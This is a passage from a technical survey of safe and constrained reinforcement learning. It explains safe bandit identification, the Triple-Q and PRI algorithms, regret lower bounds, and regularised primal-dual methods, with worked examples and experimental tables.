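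Their algorithm, Safe-LinGapE, starts with forced exploration, pulling all arms equally often at the known safe strength. It uses the results to compute a cautious estimate of the highest safe strength for each arm. It then runs LinGapE, an existing identification method, on the arms at these strengths. LinGapE finds the arm that currently looks best and its most plausible rival, then pulls whichever arm best reduces the uncertainty about the difference between them.

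Safety requires the extra phase of forced exploration. If this phase is too short, the learner underestimates how strongly it can safely play the best arm and loses a corresponding share of the reward. For example, if its estimate is 90% of the true safe strength, it can lose 10%. To keep this loss below ε, the length of the phase has to grow roughly as 1/ε². The phase also has to be longer when the arms cover some direction poorly.

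The experiment shows why an identification learner may want to test options that a regret learner would leave alone. It uses four arms in three dimensions. Arms 1 and 4 point in almost the same direction and have rewards of 2 and 1.99, while arms 2 and 3 each have a reward of zero. Arms 1 and 4 differ mainly along the direction of arm 2, so pulling arm 2 is the quickest way to tell them apart, but arm 2 is safe only up to half strength.

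| Algorithm | Average stopping time | Unsafe pulls |
|---|---|---|
| LinGapE | 1,914.7 | 93.5% |
| Safe-LinGapE | 4,254.2 | 0% |

The safe version took 2.2 times as long, averaged over ten runs. Shang and colleagues did not test a regret learner on this problem, but it would gain little by finding out how strongly it can safely pull arm 2, because one pull of arm 2 loses as much reward as about 200 pulls of arm 4. OptPess-LP and DOPE likewise extend their safe set only towards policies whose optimistic reward is still high. Their large bonuses give many policies a high optimistic reward at first, but this effect fades as the data accumulate.

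### When only the returned option must be safe

Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, let the learner test any arm, including unsafe ones, and require only the arm it returns to respect the limits, up to an error of ε. For example, an advertiser comparing bidding strategies on past data could evaluate one that would exceed the budget, because the evaluation spends no money.

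Their algorithm, BESIDE, alternates between measuring how far each arm is from the limit and measuring how its reward compares with that of the best arm it has found to be safe. It can reject an arm on whichever ground is easier to prove. In one of their examples, arm 1 is safe and has by far the highest reward of the safe arms, arm 2 is almost as good but far over the limit, and arm 3 is barely over the limit and has a low reward. BESIDE rejects arm 2 for its cost and arm 3 for its reward. It never needs to find out on which side of the limit arm 3 lies. The number of tries is of order

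(1/g₁² + 1/g₂² + 1/Δ₃²) · log(1/δ),

where g₁ and g₂ are the distances of arms 1 and 2 from the limit and Δ₃ is the reward gap of arm 3.

A learner that had to stay safe could not pull arms 2 and 3 at full strength. It would have to test them at reduced strength or infer their properties from other arms. If neither is possible, safe data can never rule out that arm 2 is both safe and better than arm 1.

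Camilleri and colleagues show that when the learner may test unsafe arms, finding the best safe arm in a linear bandit is, in the worst case, no harder than finding the best arm without constraints, up to logarithmic factors. How the learner divides its tests still matters. In simulations with 100 arms, their algorithm, BESIDE, needed up to about half as many pulls as a method that first settled which arms were safe and only then compared their rewards. They leave open how to extend their approach to learners that must also stay safe while exploring.

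## Triple-Q and PRI: from a good average to one identified policy

Most of the CMDP algorithms described so far estimate the transition probabilities and plan with them, which requires a table of about HS²A numbers. For each step, state and action, a model-free learner instead keeps a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the total reward from that point to the end of the episode. This takes only HSA numbers.

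Without a cost limit, model-free learning ends with a single good policy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state. Such a policy is deterministic, so it may be far from optimal under a cost limit. The Triple-Q algorithm instead switches between deterministic policies, so only their average is good. A later algorithm, PRI, uses short runs of Triple-Q to find where the optimal policy has to randomise, and returns one policy that meets the limit.

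### Triple-Q: a queue that acts as a price

Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced Triple-Q. Earlier model-free methods for CMDPs needed a simulator that could start from any state, and Triple-Q does not. Its name refers to a Q-value for reward, a Q-value for cost and a "virtual queue" Z. In each state it takes the action with the highest value of

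Q_r(s,a) − (Z/η) · Q_c(s,a), with η = K^0.2.

The ratio Z/η is therefore the price of cost. The learner keeps it fixed for a frame of K^0.6 episodes and then updates the queue:

Z ← [Z + (average estimated cost per episode in the frame) − b + Δ]₊.

The queue accumulates excess cost, just as a server's queue accumulates jobs that arrive faster than the server can handle them. The safety margin Δ tightens the limit from b to b − Δ.

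The multiplier has to stay fixed for a while because changing it changes which policy is best, and so changes the values the learner is estimating. At the start of each frame, Triple-Q resets its visit counts so that new observations have a larger effect on the estimates. It also updates both tables with the value of the action it takes next, rather than the best value in each table, because the action that best balances reward and cost often neither maximizes reward nor minimizes cost.

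The regret is of order H⁴√(SA)·K^(4/5)/ζ. The exponent 4/5 comes from relearning and from the margin. Relearning contributes order K^0.8 because there are K^0.4 frames and the estimation errors in each add up to order K^0.4. The margin Δ is of order K^(−0.2) so that it covers those errors. Like any tightened limit, it lowers the reward per episode by up to HΔ/ζ, which also adds up to order K^0.8 over K episodes.

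In return, the weak violation is zero or less once K is large enough. Adding up the queue updates gives

weak violation ≤ K^0.6 · (final queue length) + estimation errors − KΔ,

and the last term eventually outweighs the other two. The learner needs to know neither the Slater gap nor a safe policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) lists a version for a single continuing run, Triple-QA, which also has zero violation but regret of order T^(5/6) over T steps.

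### Why only the average is good

Suppose Triple-Q is given the rewards and costs in the two-action case, and let K be one million. A frame then lasts about 4,000 episodes and η is about 16. The theorem's margin would be far larger than the limit at this K, so this example uses a margin of Δ = 0.1. The queue grows by 0.6 in each frame of A and shrinks by 0.4 in each frame of B. The learner plays A for the first 27 frames, about 107,000 episodes, until the queue exceeds η. After that it switches between whole frames of A and whole frames of B, playing A in about 40% of them. At the end, its weak violation is about −36,000, but its strong violation is about 230,000.

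This is the familiar oscillation of primal-dual methods, occurring in blocks of thousands of episodes. No single policy the learner plays is good, so Wei and colleagues return the mixture of all K policies. Storing the mixture requires two Q-tables and a queue length for each episode. Its reward falls short by order K^(−1/5), so halving the shortfall takes 32 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many if regret were of order √K.

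They also suggest a heuristic that needs less computation. It freezes the two Q-tables after training and keeps updating only the queue. They tested it on a grid where the agent may hit obstacles up to six times per episode on average. Triple-Q found a good policy within the limit after about 20,000 episodes, and the frozen version did about as well. In the two-action case, though, the frozen version would still play blocks of A and blocks of B.

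### How few random decisions are enough

One solution relies on a theorem that Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, call limited stochasticity and credit to Koole (1988) and Ross (1989). In a CMDP with N cost limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most N state-step pairs and takes a fixed action in each of the others.

The proof counts equations in the linear programme for the occupancy measure:

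1. The programme has HSA unknowns, so at a corner of the permitted set at least HSA of its constraints hold with equality.
2. Only HS flow equations and N cost limits are available for this. The remaining equalities, at least HSA − HS − N of them, must be unknowns equal to zero.
3. At most HS + N unknowns are therefore positive.
4. Every place needs at least one positive entry, for the action the policy takes there. That leaves at most N entries for second or third actions. (Places that the policy never reaches drop out of the count on both sides.)

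The two-action case has one state, two unknowns, one flow equation and one constraint. At most two unknowns can be positive, and at the optimum both equal 1/2. The policy therefore randomises once, the maximum the theorem allows. When N = 0, the theorem reduces to the fact that an unconstrained problem has a deterministic optimal policy.

The theorem guarantees that one such policy exists, but other optimal policies may randomise more. In the earlier example, where an episode repeats the two-action choice 100 times with a cost limit of 50, tossing a fair coin at each of the 100 steps is optimal. Playing A for the first 50 steps and B for the rest is also optimal, and it involves no randomisation. If the limit is 50.5, a single coin toss at step 51 is enough, and every episode has a total cost of 50 or 51.

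A policy with few random decisions is equivalent to a mixture of few deterministic policies, because all the random choices can be made before the episode starts. With N limits, the mixture contains at most 2^N deterministic policies. With one limit, the optimal policy is therefore equivalent to a mixture of two deterministic policies that differ in a single action, whereas Triple-Q returns a mixture of K policies.

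### PRI: prune, refine, identify

PRI stands for pruning, refinement and identification. It works with a limit that is stricter than b by log²K/√K.

In its pruning phase, PRI first runs Triple-Q several times from scratch, for only K^0.25 episodes each, and deletes actions that most of these runs rarely use. It then tests each remaining action by repeatedly running Triple-Q with and without it. PRI deletes the action if, in most of these comparisons, the average rewards are close and the stricter limits still hold. If an action turns out to be necessary, PRI tests whether it is sufficient on its own and, if so, deletes the other actions in that place. The phase ends when any further deletion would remove every optimal policy. By the theorem, at most N places then still have more than one action.

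These runs can be short because each only has to show whether a good policy still exists. In the two-action case, deleting B makes the learner exceed the limit by 1/2, and deleting A reduces its reward by 1/2. Both effects are large, so PRI keeps both actions.

The remaining actions define M deterministic policies, with M at most 2^N. In the refinement phase, PRI learns how often to play each one. It runs √K rounds of √K episodes each. In each round it plays every policy in proportion to its current weight, updates its estimates of each policy's reward and cost, and solves a small linear programme for new weights. The programme maximises the estimated average reward while keeping the average cost close to the stricter limit. Its unknowns are the M weights, so its size does not depend on the number of states.

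After t rounds, the estimation error is of order H/√(t√K), up to logarithmic factors. Multiplying this by the √K episodes in each round and summing over rounds gives regret of order H√K.

**Identification.** PRI plays the final mixture for another K episodes and counts how often it takes each action in each place. The returned policy uses these frequencies as its probabilities:

π_h(a|s) = N_h(s,a) / Σ_a′ N_h(s,a′).

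PRI measures the mixture's visits instead of computing them from transition probabilities, so it needs no model. After pruning, a place with only one action left gets probability 1 whatever the count, so sampling error affects only the N places with a choice. If the mixture seldom reaches one of these places, the estimate there is less accurate, but the policy also seldom uses that estimate.

### What PRI guarantees

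The guarantee assumes that the problem is well separated. This means that if removing a set of actions rules out every optimal policy, the best remaining policy loses at least σ in reward or exceeds some limit by at least σ, where σ is a positive constant that does not shrink as K grows. In the two-action case, σ is 1/2. Exact ties are harmless because PRI can delete one of two equally good actions and keep the other, but near-ties can violate the assumption.

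For a well-separated problem with a positive Slater gap and K sufficiently large, Zhou and colleagues prove that over about 2K episodes PRI has

- regret of order H√K, up to logarithms;
- a weak violation of zero or less;
- a final policy that meets every limit and is within order 1/√K of optimal, with probability 1 − O(1/√K), again up to logarithms.

The final policy is strictly feasible. The regret improves on Triple-Q's K^(4/5), and its leading term does not contain S or A, unlike those of the OptCMDP and DOPE bounds. That term still depends on the Slater gap, because the stricter limit reduces the reward by up to H·log²K/(ζ√K) per episode.

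The violation is zero only because episodes below the limit may offset episodes above it. During refinement PRI plays its deterministic policies in turn, and in the two-action case one of them is "always A". Every episode that plays it exceeds the limit by 1/2, so the strong violation grows in proportion to K. Zhou and colleagues describe a modified version that draws one of the policies at random before each episode, with the current weights as probabilities. The expected cost of each episode then stays near the limit and the strong violation is of order H√K, although the number of costly episodes stays about the same. Nearly all of this violation falls in the refinement phase, since the margin covers the errors during identification.

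### Why separation no longer gives logarithmic regret

In an unconstrained problem with a clear gap between the best policy and the rest, regret can grow as slowly as log K. There are finitely many deterministic policies, and a learner that has found the best one can play it exactly, with no further regret.

A cost limit changes this because the best policy may randomise with a probability that depends on unknown quantities. Suppose the cost of A in the two-action case is an unknown c near 1. The right probability of playing A is then 1/(2c). After k episodes, the learner's estimate of c is off by about 1/√k, and so its probability of playing A is off by a similar amount. The resulting losses add up to order √K, even though the learner established early on that it must randomise between A and B.

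*Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) turns this idea into a lower bound. In its example, the learner picks a number x between 0 and 1, receives reward x and incurs a cost ax, which must not exceed 1/4. The unknown a is either (1 + κ)/2 or (1 − κ)/2. The best x is close to 1/2 in both cases. The other corners are clearly bad, since x = 0 loses at least 2/5 in reward and x = 1 exceeds the limit by at least 1/8. With κ = 1/√T, however, the learner cannot reliably distinguish the two values of a from T noisy observations. An x that is safe for the larger a gives up reward if a is the smaller value, so either the strong regret or the strong violation is of order √T.

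The algorithm's design partly determines which of the two grows. Chen and colleagues' own algorithm is optimistic about both reward and cost, as OptCMDP is. Its strong regret grows only like log²T, while its strong violation is of order √T. If one ignores violations below a fixed tolerance, both grow like log²T. This trade-off may be preferable when limits have some slack built in, as in much engineering design.

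Zhou and colleagues adapted the example to a CMDP. One action earns 1 and costs 1 per step. The other earns nothing and leads to a cost-free state with probability p, and otherwise to a state that costs 1/2 per step. The limit is 2/3 per step, so the best policy takes the second action with probability 2/(3(1 + p)). The learner must handle both p = 1/2 and p = 1/2 + 1/√K. For K = 1 million, the best policies take the second action with probabilities 0.4444 and 0.4441. The problem is well separated, because removing either action would lower the reward or exceed the cost limit by at least (H − 1)/3. By their theorem, every learner still has regret or violation of order H√K on one of the two versions, which matches the bound for PRI up to logarithms.

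### The lower bound depends on which score one uses

The proof assumes that the learner chooses a probability between the two optimal values in every episode. This assumption matters because the theorem uses weak scores. It would be harmless for strong scores, because the nearer optimal value is at least as good as any probability outside the range.

A learner can take the costly action whenever its total cost so far is within the allowance and the other action otherwise, without ever estimating p. This keeps its total cost within about one episode's cost of the allowance. Expected reward and expected cost rise and fall together in this example, so both expected weak scores stay at order H however large K is. The example therefore establishes the √K lower bound, which the modified PRI matches, for strong regret and strong violation but not for the weak scores in the theorem.

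Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, use this kind of cancellation deliberately. Their learner can query any state and action without having to reach that state first. It first identifies which entries of the optimal occupancy measure are positive and which limits bind. After every round, it solves for the values of those entries again using the remaining budget, so if earlier solutions used more than their share of the cost, later ones get less. The returned policy is an average of these solutions, and regret and violation grow only logarithmically with the number of queries. This reduces the number of queries needed for an error of ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on the gap between the best corner and the next best. Jiang and Ye also describe extensions to episodes and to learners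 without direct queries.

The two-version argument still applies to any single run. An algorithm cannot estimate the right probability more precisely than about 1/√N from N noisy observations, so an improvement to order 1/N must come from errors that cancel on average.

Such results suit bandits with a total budget for the whole run, where only the total matters. *Logarithmic regret bounds for Bandits with Knapsacks* (2015) proves logarithmic regret for these problems. With several resources, its proof requires either a single best combination of arms and binding budgets, or budget ratios that settle quickly. Otherwise two combinations can tie, and small changes in the budgets make each slightly worse in turn.

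### Experiments

Zhou and colleagues compared PRI with Triple-Q on two small problems. The first is a synthetic CMDP with three states, three actions and three steps. It requires an expected utility of at least 2, which is equivalent to a cost limit of 1. The second is a grid world in which an agent has six steps to reach a target. Crossing an obstacle costs 1, and the expected cost must be at most 0.5.

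| Problem | Algorithm | Regret | Weak violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 8 million episodes | Triple-Q | 1,570,000 | −417,000 |
| Synthetic, 8 million episodes | PRI | 68,900 | −80,000 |
| Grid world, over 10 million episodes | Triple-Q | 3,190,000 | −527,000 |
| Grid world, over 10 million episodes | PRI | 169,000 | −6,510 |

Triple-Q's regret was about 23 times PRI's on the first problem and 19 times on the second. On the synthetic problem, Triple-Q fell short of the optimal reward by about 0.2 per episode, or an eighth, while PRI fell short by less than 0.01. Triple-Q also stayed further below the limit than it had to.

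PRI's final policy for the synthetic problem achieved a reward of 1.561, compared with an optimum of 1.573, and a utility of 2.016, above the required 2. It randomises only once, at the first step, taking one action with probability 0.06 and another with probability 0.94. In the grid world, the final policy achieved a reward of 5.000 at a cost of 0.499, and it also randomises only once.

Pruning was faster than the theoretical worst case. In the grid world, the initial usage counts left about 200 combinations of step, state and action to examine, and most of these were eliminated after very few comparisons. Zhou and colleagues also added a rule that stops a comparison early if the reduced set of actions is performing badly.

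The experiments did not include a model-based learner such as OptCMDP, whose regret is also of order √K and whose linear programme is easy to solve for a problem with three states. PRI performed much better than Triple-Q, but it may not be the best choice for problems of this size.

### How large "sufficiently large" is

Both theorems hold only when K is large enough, and this is where the dependence on S and A reappears. Triple-Q's theorem needs K to be at least

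(16·√(SAH⁶ι³)/ζ)⁵,

where ι is 128 times a logarithm of K. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ζ = 1, that is about 6 × 10⁵⁶ episodes. Even the two-action case needs about 5 × 10³⁸. PRI relies on this theorem for pruning runs that last only K^0.25 episodes, so for the two-action case its own K would have to be around 10¹⁵⁵. (Zhou and colleagues note that another model-free algorithm with sublinear regret and violation could take Triple-Q's place.)

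Three further conditions come from PRI itself:

- A comparison treats two average rewards as close if they differ by at most 4/K^0.03. The proof needs this tolerance to be below σ/2, which means K ≥ (8/σ)^(100/3). For σ = 1 that is about 10³⁰.
- The safety margin is of order log²K/√K, while the errors it must cover are of order H·log K/√K. So log K has to exceed a multiple of H, and K has to grow exponentially with the length of the episode.
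- Refinement gives each deterministic policy a weight of at least 1/log K, so there can be at most log K of them. With five limits and 32 policies, K must be at least e³², or about 80 trillion.

These numbers describe what the proofs guarantee, and PRI worked with far fewer episodes in the experiments. But Zhou and colleagues set the phase lengths by hand. On the synthetic problem, each pruning run lasted 100,000 episodes. The formula K^0.25 would have allowed 51 with K at 7 million, the length they give for the refinement phase. The tolerance for comparing rewards would have been about 2.5, more than the optimal reward. The experiments therefore support the three-phase design but do not test the settings for which the theorem holds.

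Separation can also fail in ordinary problems, because σ shrinks when an important state is hard to reach. In the two-route example, deleting the right action in s2 lowers the achievable reward by only 0.001, so σ is at most 0.001, and the condition on the reward comparison alone would require about 10¹³⁰ episodes. A user who can accept that loss would not mind if PRI deleted the action, but the theorem would then give no guarantee, because it covers only runs in which pruning keeps an exactly optimal policy.

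## Regularised primal-dual methods: making the last policy the good one

PRI obtains a single policy by playing a mixture and counting how often it takes each action. Another approach is to stop primal-dual methods from oscillating, so that the learner's final policy is itself close to optimal. This is usually done by regularisation, which adds to the Lagrangian a small bonus for policies that randomise and a small penalty on large Lagrange multipliers. These terms damp the oscillation, but they also shift the point to which the learner converges. Weaker regularisation makes the final policy more accurate but slows convergence, and most of the theory concerns this trade-off.

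### Two added terms

The regularised Lagrangian is

L_τ(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − b) + τ · Ent(π) + (τ/2) · λ²,

where τ > 0 sets the strength of the regularisation. Ent(π) is the entropy of the policy, the expected sum of −log π_h(a|s) over an episode. It is zero for a deterministic policy and largest for one that picks all actions equally often. The learner chooses the policy to maximise L_τ and the price to minimise it, so the last term discourages high prices.

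Müller and colleagues point out that the entropy term adds curvature in the occupancy measure, which the reward and cost lack, and the squared term adds curvature in the Lagrange multiplier. This curvature damps the oscillations and gives L_τ exactly one saddle point (π_τ, λ_τ), where the policy and the multiplier are each the best response to the other.

Entropy also removes the jump in the learner's best response. In the two-action case, the policy that maximises L_τ at price λ plays A with probability

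p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − λ)/τ)).

With τ = 0.1, p falls smoothly from 0.73 at a Lagrange multiplier of 0.9 to 0.27 at 1.1, whereas without entropy it drops from 1 to 0 as the multiplier passes 1. The table shows how this affects the alternating learner, which plays its best response in every episode and then updates the multiplier. The multiplier starts at 0.75, the step size is 0.2, and the regularised version uses τ = 0.1.

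| Episode | Price, plain | p, plain | Price, regularised | p, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

The plain learner keeps alternating between A and B. The regularised learner approaches a Lagrange multiplier of 0.961 and p = 0.596 without oscillating. It still violates the limit of 1/2 because regularisation introduces bias.

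### The update formulas

With regularisation, the gradual updates of OptPrimalDual-CMDP become

π_{k+1}(a|s) proportional to π_k(a|s) · exp(η Q_k(s,a)),

λ_{k+1} = (1 − ητ) λ_k + η (V_c(π_k) − b), clipped to the range from 0 to λ_max.

Q_k(s,a) is the value of action a at the current Lagrange multiplier, as before, except that the reward at each step also includes −τ log π_k(a|s), a bonus for actions the learner rarely takes.

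In the two-action case the policy update has a simple form. Write x = log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p = 1/2. Then

x_{k+1} = (1 − ητ) x_k + η (1 − λ_k).

Each update therefore multiplies both x and λ by 1 − ητ before adding the usual correction. With η = 0.01 and no regularisation, p swings between about 0.10 and 0.90 indefinitely. With τ = 0.1 and the same starting point, it rises to 0.87, falls to 0.42, rises to 0.68 and settles at 0.596. Near the end, the swing shrinks to 28% of its previous size with each cycle of about 1,280 episodes.

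### A potential that shrinks

To prove that the swings die out, one needs a measure of distance that falls even while the policy is moving the wrong way. The standard choice combines the errors in the policy and the price:

Φ_k = Σ_h E[ KL(π_τ(·|s) ‖ π_k(·|s)) ] + ½ (λ_k − λ_τ)².

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the expectation is over the states that π_τ visits at step h. In the two-action run, Φ falls as follows.

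| Episode | p | Price | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 350 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 720 | 0.64 | 1.45 | 0.12 |
| 1,030 | 0.42 | 1.03 | 0.07 |
| 1,670 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

By episode 350 the policy is much further from its target than at the start, but the multiplier λ has moved close enough to its own target that the potential, which combines the two errors, is lower. Without regularisation, error shifts back and forth between the policy and the multiplier, and the potential never falls. The plain method's potential, measured from p = 1/2 and λ = 1, starts at 0.5 and stays at exactly 0.5 in the limit of very small steps.

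With steps of finite size, each update also pushes the learner slightly outwards, by an amount of order η². When the learner can compute all values exactly, the general inequality is

Φ_{k+1} ≤ (1 − ητ) Φ_k + η² C,

where C depends on the size of the problem and the highest allowed price. The guaranteed potential decays over about 1/(ητ) updates to a floor of order ηC/τ, so η has to be small compared with τ.

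### The bias

The two-action learner settles 0.096 over the limit because of the penalty on the multiplier. If a policy exceeds the limit by g, the multiplier that minimises L_τ is g/τ, so at the saddle point the overrun equals τλ_τ, or 0.1 × 0.961. With this penalty, the multiplier can stay near 1 only if the policy keeps violating the constraint. The entropy term adds no bias here because it happens to favour p = 1/2. In general it makes the policy more random and reduces reward somewhat.

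Tran and colleagues bound both effects for a problem with H steps, A actions and Slater gap ζ:

reward shortfall of π_k ≤ H^(3/2) √(2Φ_k) + τH log A,

overrun of π_k ≤ H^(3/2) √(2Φ_k) + τH(1 + τ log A)/ζ.

The terms with Φ_k measure how far the learner still is from the saddle point, and the other terms measure how far the saddle point is from the optimum. A learner can offset the overrun by tightening the limit. In this example, lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 cancels the overrun exactly.

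These bounds show why convergence is slow. An error of ε requires τ of order ε and Φ of order ε². Keeping the floor ηC/τ that small requires η of order ε³, so the learner needs about 1/(ητ), or ε^(−4), updates. In the two-action case, lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the final overrun from 0.096 to 0.01, but the swings take about eleven times as long to die away.

### The first guarantee: a known model

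Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, proved the first guarantee of this kind for a method that updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier at the same pace. Earlier guarantees with explicit rates covered averages or mixtures of past policies, or needed a nested loop that nearly solved a planning problem before each multiplier update. They study an infinite-horizon problem in which a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, for some γ below 1. The learner knows the model and collects no episodes, so they measure effort by the number of gradient evaluations, each of which computes the values of one policy.

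The regularised method uses τ of order ε² and η of order ε⁴. After about ε^(−6) updates, every later policy has reward within ε of optimal and violates the constraint by at most ε. The proof covers a single constraint and requires every action to keep a small minimum probability, because log π_k(a|s) would otherwise be unbounded. Enforcing this minimum means solving a small optimisation problem at each update.

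The same paper proposes a method without regularisation terms, so it avoids the bias they introduce. Each update takes a trial step using the previous gradient, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using the gradient at the trial point. This lets the learner react to where the Lagrange multiplier is heading, and the number of updates grows only like log²(1/ε). The method is called optimistic gradient in optimisation theory, but the name does not refer to optimism about uncertain rewards. The guarantee assumes that the run can start in any state and that all optimal policies have the same state-visit frequencies. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that the rate depends on constants that may be unbounded.

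In a simulation by Ding and colleagues, the plain primal-dual method was still oscillating at the end, and its last policy violated the constraint. The last policies of the regularised and optimistic methods both satisfied it. The regularised method oscillated at first and settled at a slightly lower reward, as expected from its bias, while the optimistic method barely oscillated. The PID method of Stooke and colleagues was as steady as the optimistic method but earned far less reward.

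### An unknown model

Müller and colleagues extended the regularised method to several constraints and removed the minimum probabilities, so the updates take the closed form given above. They proved that about ε^(−10) updates are enough when the values are exact. They then replaced the exact values with optimistic estimates from data, including one of the entropy that the policy will collect in later steps. The resulting algorithm evaluates a few value functions per episode and never solves a planning problem.

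Its strong regret and strong violation are both of order K^(13/14), or about K^0.93. This showed that an efficient primal-dual method can keep both growing more slowly than K, a question Efroni and colleagues had left open. OptAug-CMDP had already done so, but with a computationally demanding inner problem. The average error per episode still falls very slowly. Ignoring constants, it is K^(−1/14), which is 0.37 after a million episodes and reaches 0.1 only after 10^14.

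In the simulations, the regularised algorithm did better than the plain one on the strong scores but worse on the weak ones, where the plain algorithm's errors cancel. These simulations used a step size and τ chosen by experiment. With the theorem's values, regularisation takes many episodes to show any benefit. The experiments therefore support the damping mechanism but not the settings behind the K^0.93 bound.

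### When a good last policy implies low strong regret

A last-iterate guarantee also limits strong regret if it covers every sufficiently late policy, not just the final one, and the error tends to zero. For example, an error of order k^(−a) in episode k, with a between 0 and 1, adds up to order K^(1−a) over K episodes.

A guarantee tuned to one value of ε is weaker, because the learner fixes τ and η in advance and its policies can stay ε over the limit for as long as it runs. In the two-action case with τ = 0.1, the strong violation after 10,000 episodes is about 1,100, not much below the 1,400 of the unregularised method. The policies no longer oscillate, but nearly every episode is over the limit, so the violation then keeps growing by almost 0.1 per episode and reaches about 9,700 after 100,000 episodes.

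A learner that knows K in advance can choose ε to suit it. The K^0.93 bound is obtained this way, with τ set to K^(−1/7) and the cap on the Lagrange multiplier proportional to K^(1/14), so that shortfall and overrun both end up of order K^(−1/14). The bound no longer applies if learning continues past K episodes. Some theorems cover only the final policy and do not bound the strong regret accumulated during learning.

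A uniform-PAC guarantee avoids choosing ε or K beforehand. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ε > 0 simultaneously, the number of episodes whose policy falls short of the optimum by more than ε or exceeds a limit by more than ε is at most a polynomial in 1/ε. The learner considered earlier, which plays A in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on and otherwise tosses a fair coin, does not satisfy this requirement because its bad episodes never stop. A uniform-PAC guarantee allows only finitely many bad episodes for each ε, so the policies converge to the optimum. A regularised learner therefore has to weaken its regularisation over time, because the bias from a fixed τ would remain.

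Kitamura, Kozuno and others gave such a guarantee for an unknown CMDP in 2024, again with a regularised primal-dual method. Tran and colleagues report that the number of bad episodes is of order ε^(−7), which implies a bound on the strong scores. If at most C/ε⁷ episodes have an error above ε, then the j-th worst episode has an error of at most (C/j)^(1/7), and the errors add up to order K^(6/7) over K episodes. Ignoring constants, the average error at a million episodes is about 0.14 instead of 0.37.

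### Keeping the price range fixed

The analysis by Müller and colleagues implies that reaching a final policy within ε takes about ε^(−14) episodes. Tran and colleagues reduced this to ε^(−6), mostly by showing that the learner does not need to allow very large Lagrange multipliers.

The difficulty lies in the rule that the overrun at the saddle point equals τλ_τ. It holds only if λ_τ is below the cap λ_max. At the cap, the price can no longer rise to match the violation, and the overrun could be anything from τλ_max upwards. The earlier proof did not exclude this case. It used a cruder argument instead, which bounds the overrun by roughly

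τλ_max + H²/(ζλ_max).

Making both terms small requires λ_max of order 1/ε and τ of order ε².

Tran and colleagues show that λ_τ never reaches a suitably chosen fixed cap, by bounding the value of L_τ at the saddle point from both sides. For a single constraint:

1. The policy π_τ is the best response to λ_τ, so it does at least as well as the safest policy, which is ζ below the limit. The value is therefore at least ζλ_τ.
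2. The price λ_τ is the best response to π_τ, so the value is no higher than it would be at a price of zero. It is therefore at most H + τH log A, the largest possible reward plus the largest possible entropy bonus.
3. Together these give λ_τ ≤ H(1 + τ log A)/ζ.

A cap of 2H(1 + log A)/ζ exceeds this bound for every τ up to 1, however small ε is. In the two-action case with τ = 0.1, the bound is 2.14, the cap is 6.8, and the actual λ_τ is 0.961.

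Estimation errors make a high price range expensive, because the learner multiplies its errors about cost by the price. Suppose it collects one episode per update and reuses all its data. At the end of the run, these errors contribute about

λ_max² · √(η/τ)

to the potential, which has to be of order ε². With a fixed range and τ of order ε, this allows η of order ε⁵, and the run takes about 1/(ητ), or ε^(−6), episodes. With λ_max of order 1/ε and τ of order ε², η has to be of order ε^10, and the run takes ε^(−12) episodes. The rest of the improvement on ε^(−14) comes from using the shrinkage of the potential more fully and tuning the settings to the final policy alone. The new theorem accordingly covers only that policy, whereas the older one also controls the strong regret along the way.

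Other factors in the bound are still very large. For a tabular problem with one constraint, the bound is of order (SA)³H^16/(ζ⁶ε⁶). With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ζ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 6 × 10^26 episodes, compared with 400 million for the mixture that OptCMDP returns.

### Many states and one set of parameters

Tran and colleagues also cover problems with too many states to list in a table. Their learner estimates Q-values by regression, without modelling the transitions, and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It stores its policy as a short list of parameters, which it uses to score each action from known features of the state and action. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's score.

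A good last iterate is more valuable for policies of this kind, because the average of two of them is usually not a policy of the same form. Averaging their parameters does give a policy of that form, but without the mixture's guarantees on reward and cost. A user who wants one compact policy therefore has to find it another way.

The compact form adds an error at every update, because the scores may not represent the ideal new policy exactly. The algorithm fits only the differences between actions' scores, since adding the same amount to all scores in a state doesn't change the policy. Even so, an error of ε_act per update contributes up to H^(5/3)·(ε_act/ζ)^(1/3) to the final error. With H = 10, ζ = 1 and a target of 0.1, ε_act has to be about 10^(−8).

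The experiment uses a small synthetic problem with four steps, ten states, six actions and six features, and requires an expected utility of at least 2.14, equivalent to a cost limit of 1.86. The regularised learner, with τ = 0.02, and a plain one, with τ = 0, each made 15,000 updates. In one version, the learner collected 32,000 fresh episodes for every update, or 480 million per run. In the other, it added one episode per update and reused all earlier data. To measure the remaining oscillation, Tran and colleagues took the constraint errors from the last 2,000 updates, discarded the top and bottom tenth, and recorded the width of the remaining range. The table gives the median over 30 runs.

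| Data | Regularised | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh episodes for every update | 0.0027 | 0.2234 |
| One new episode, old data reused | 0.0068 | 0.1790 |

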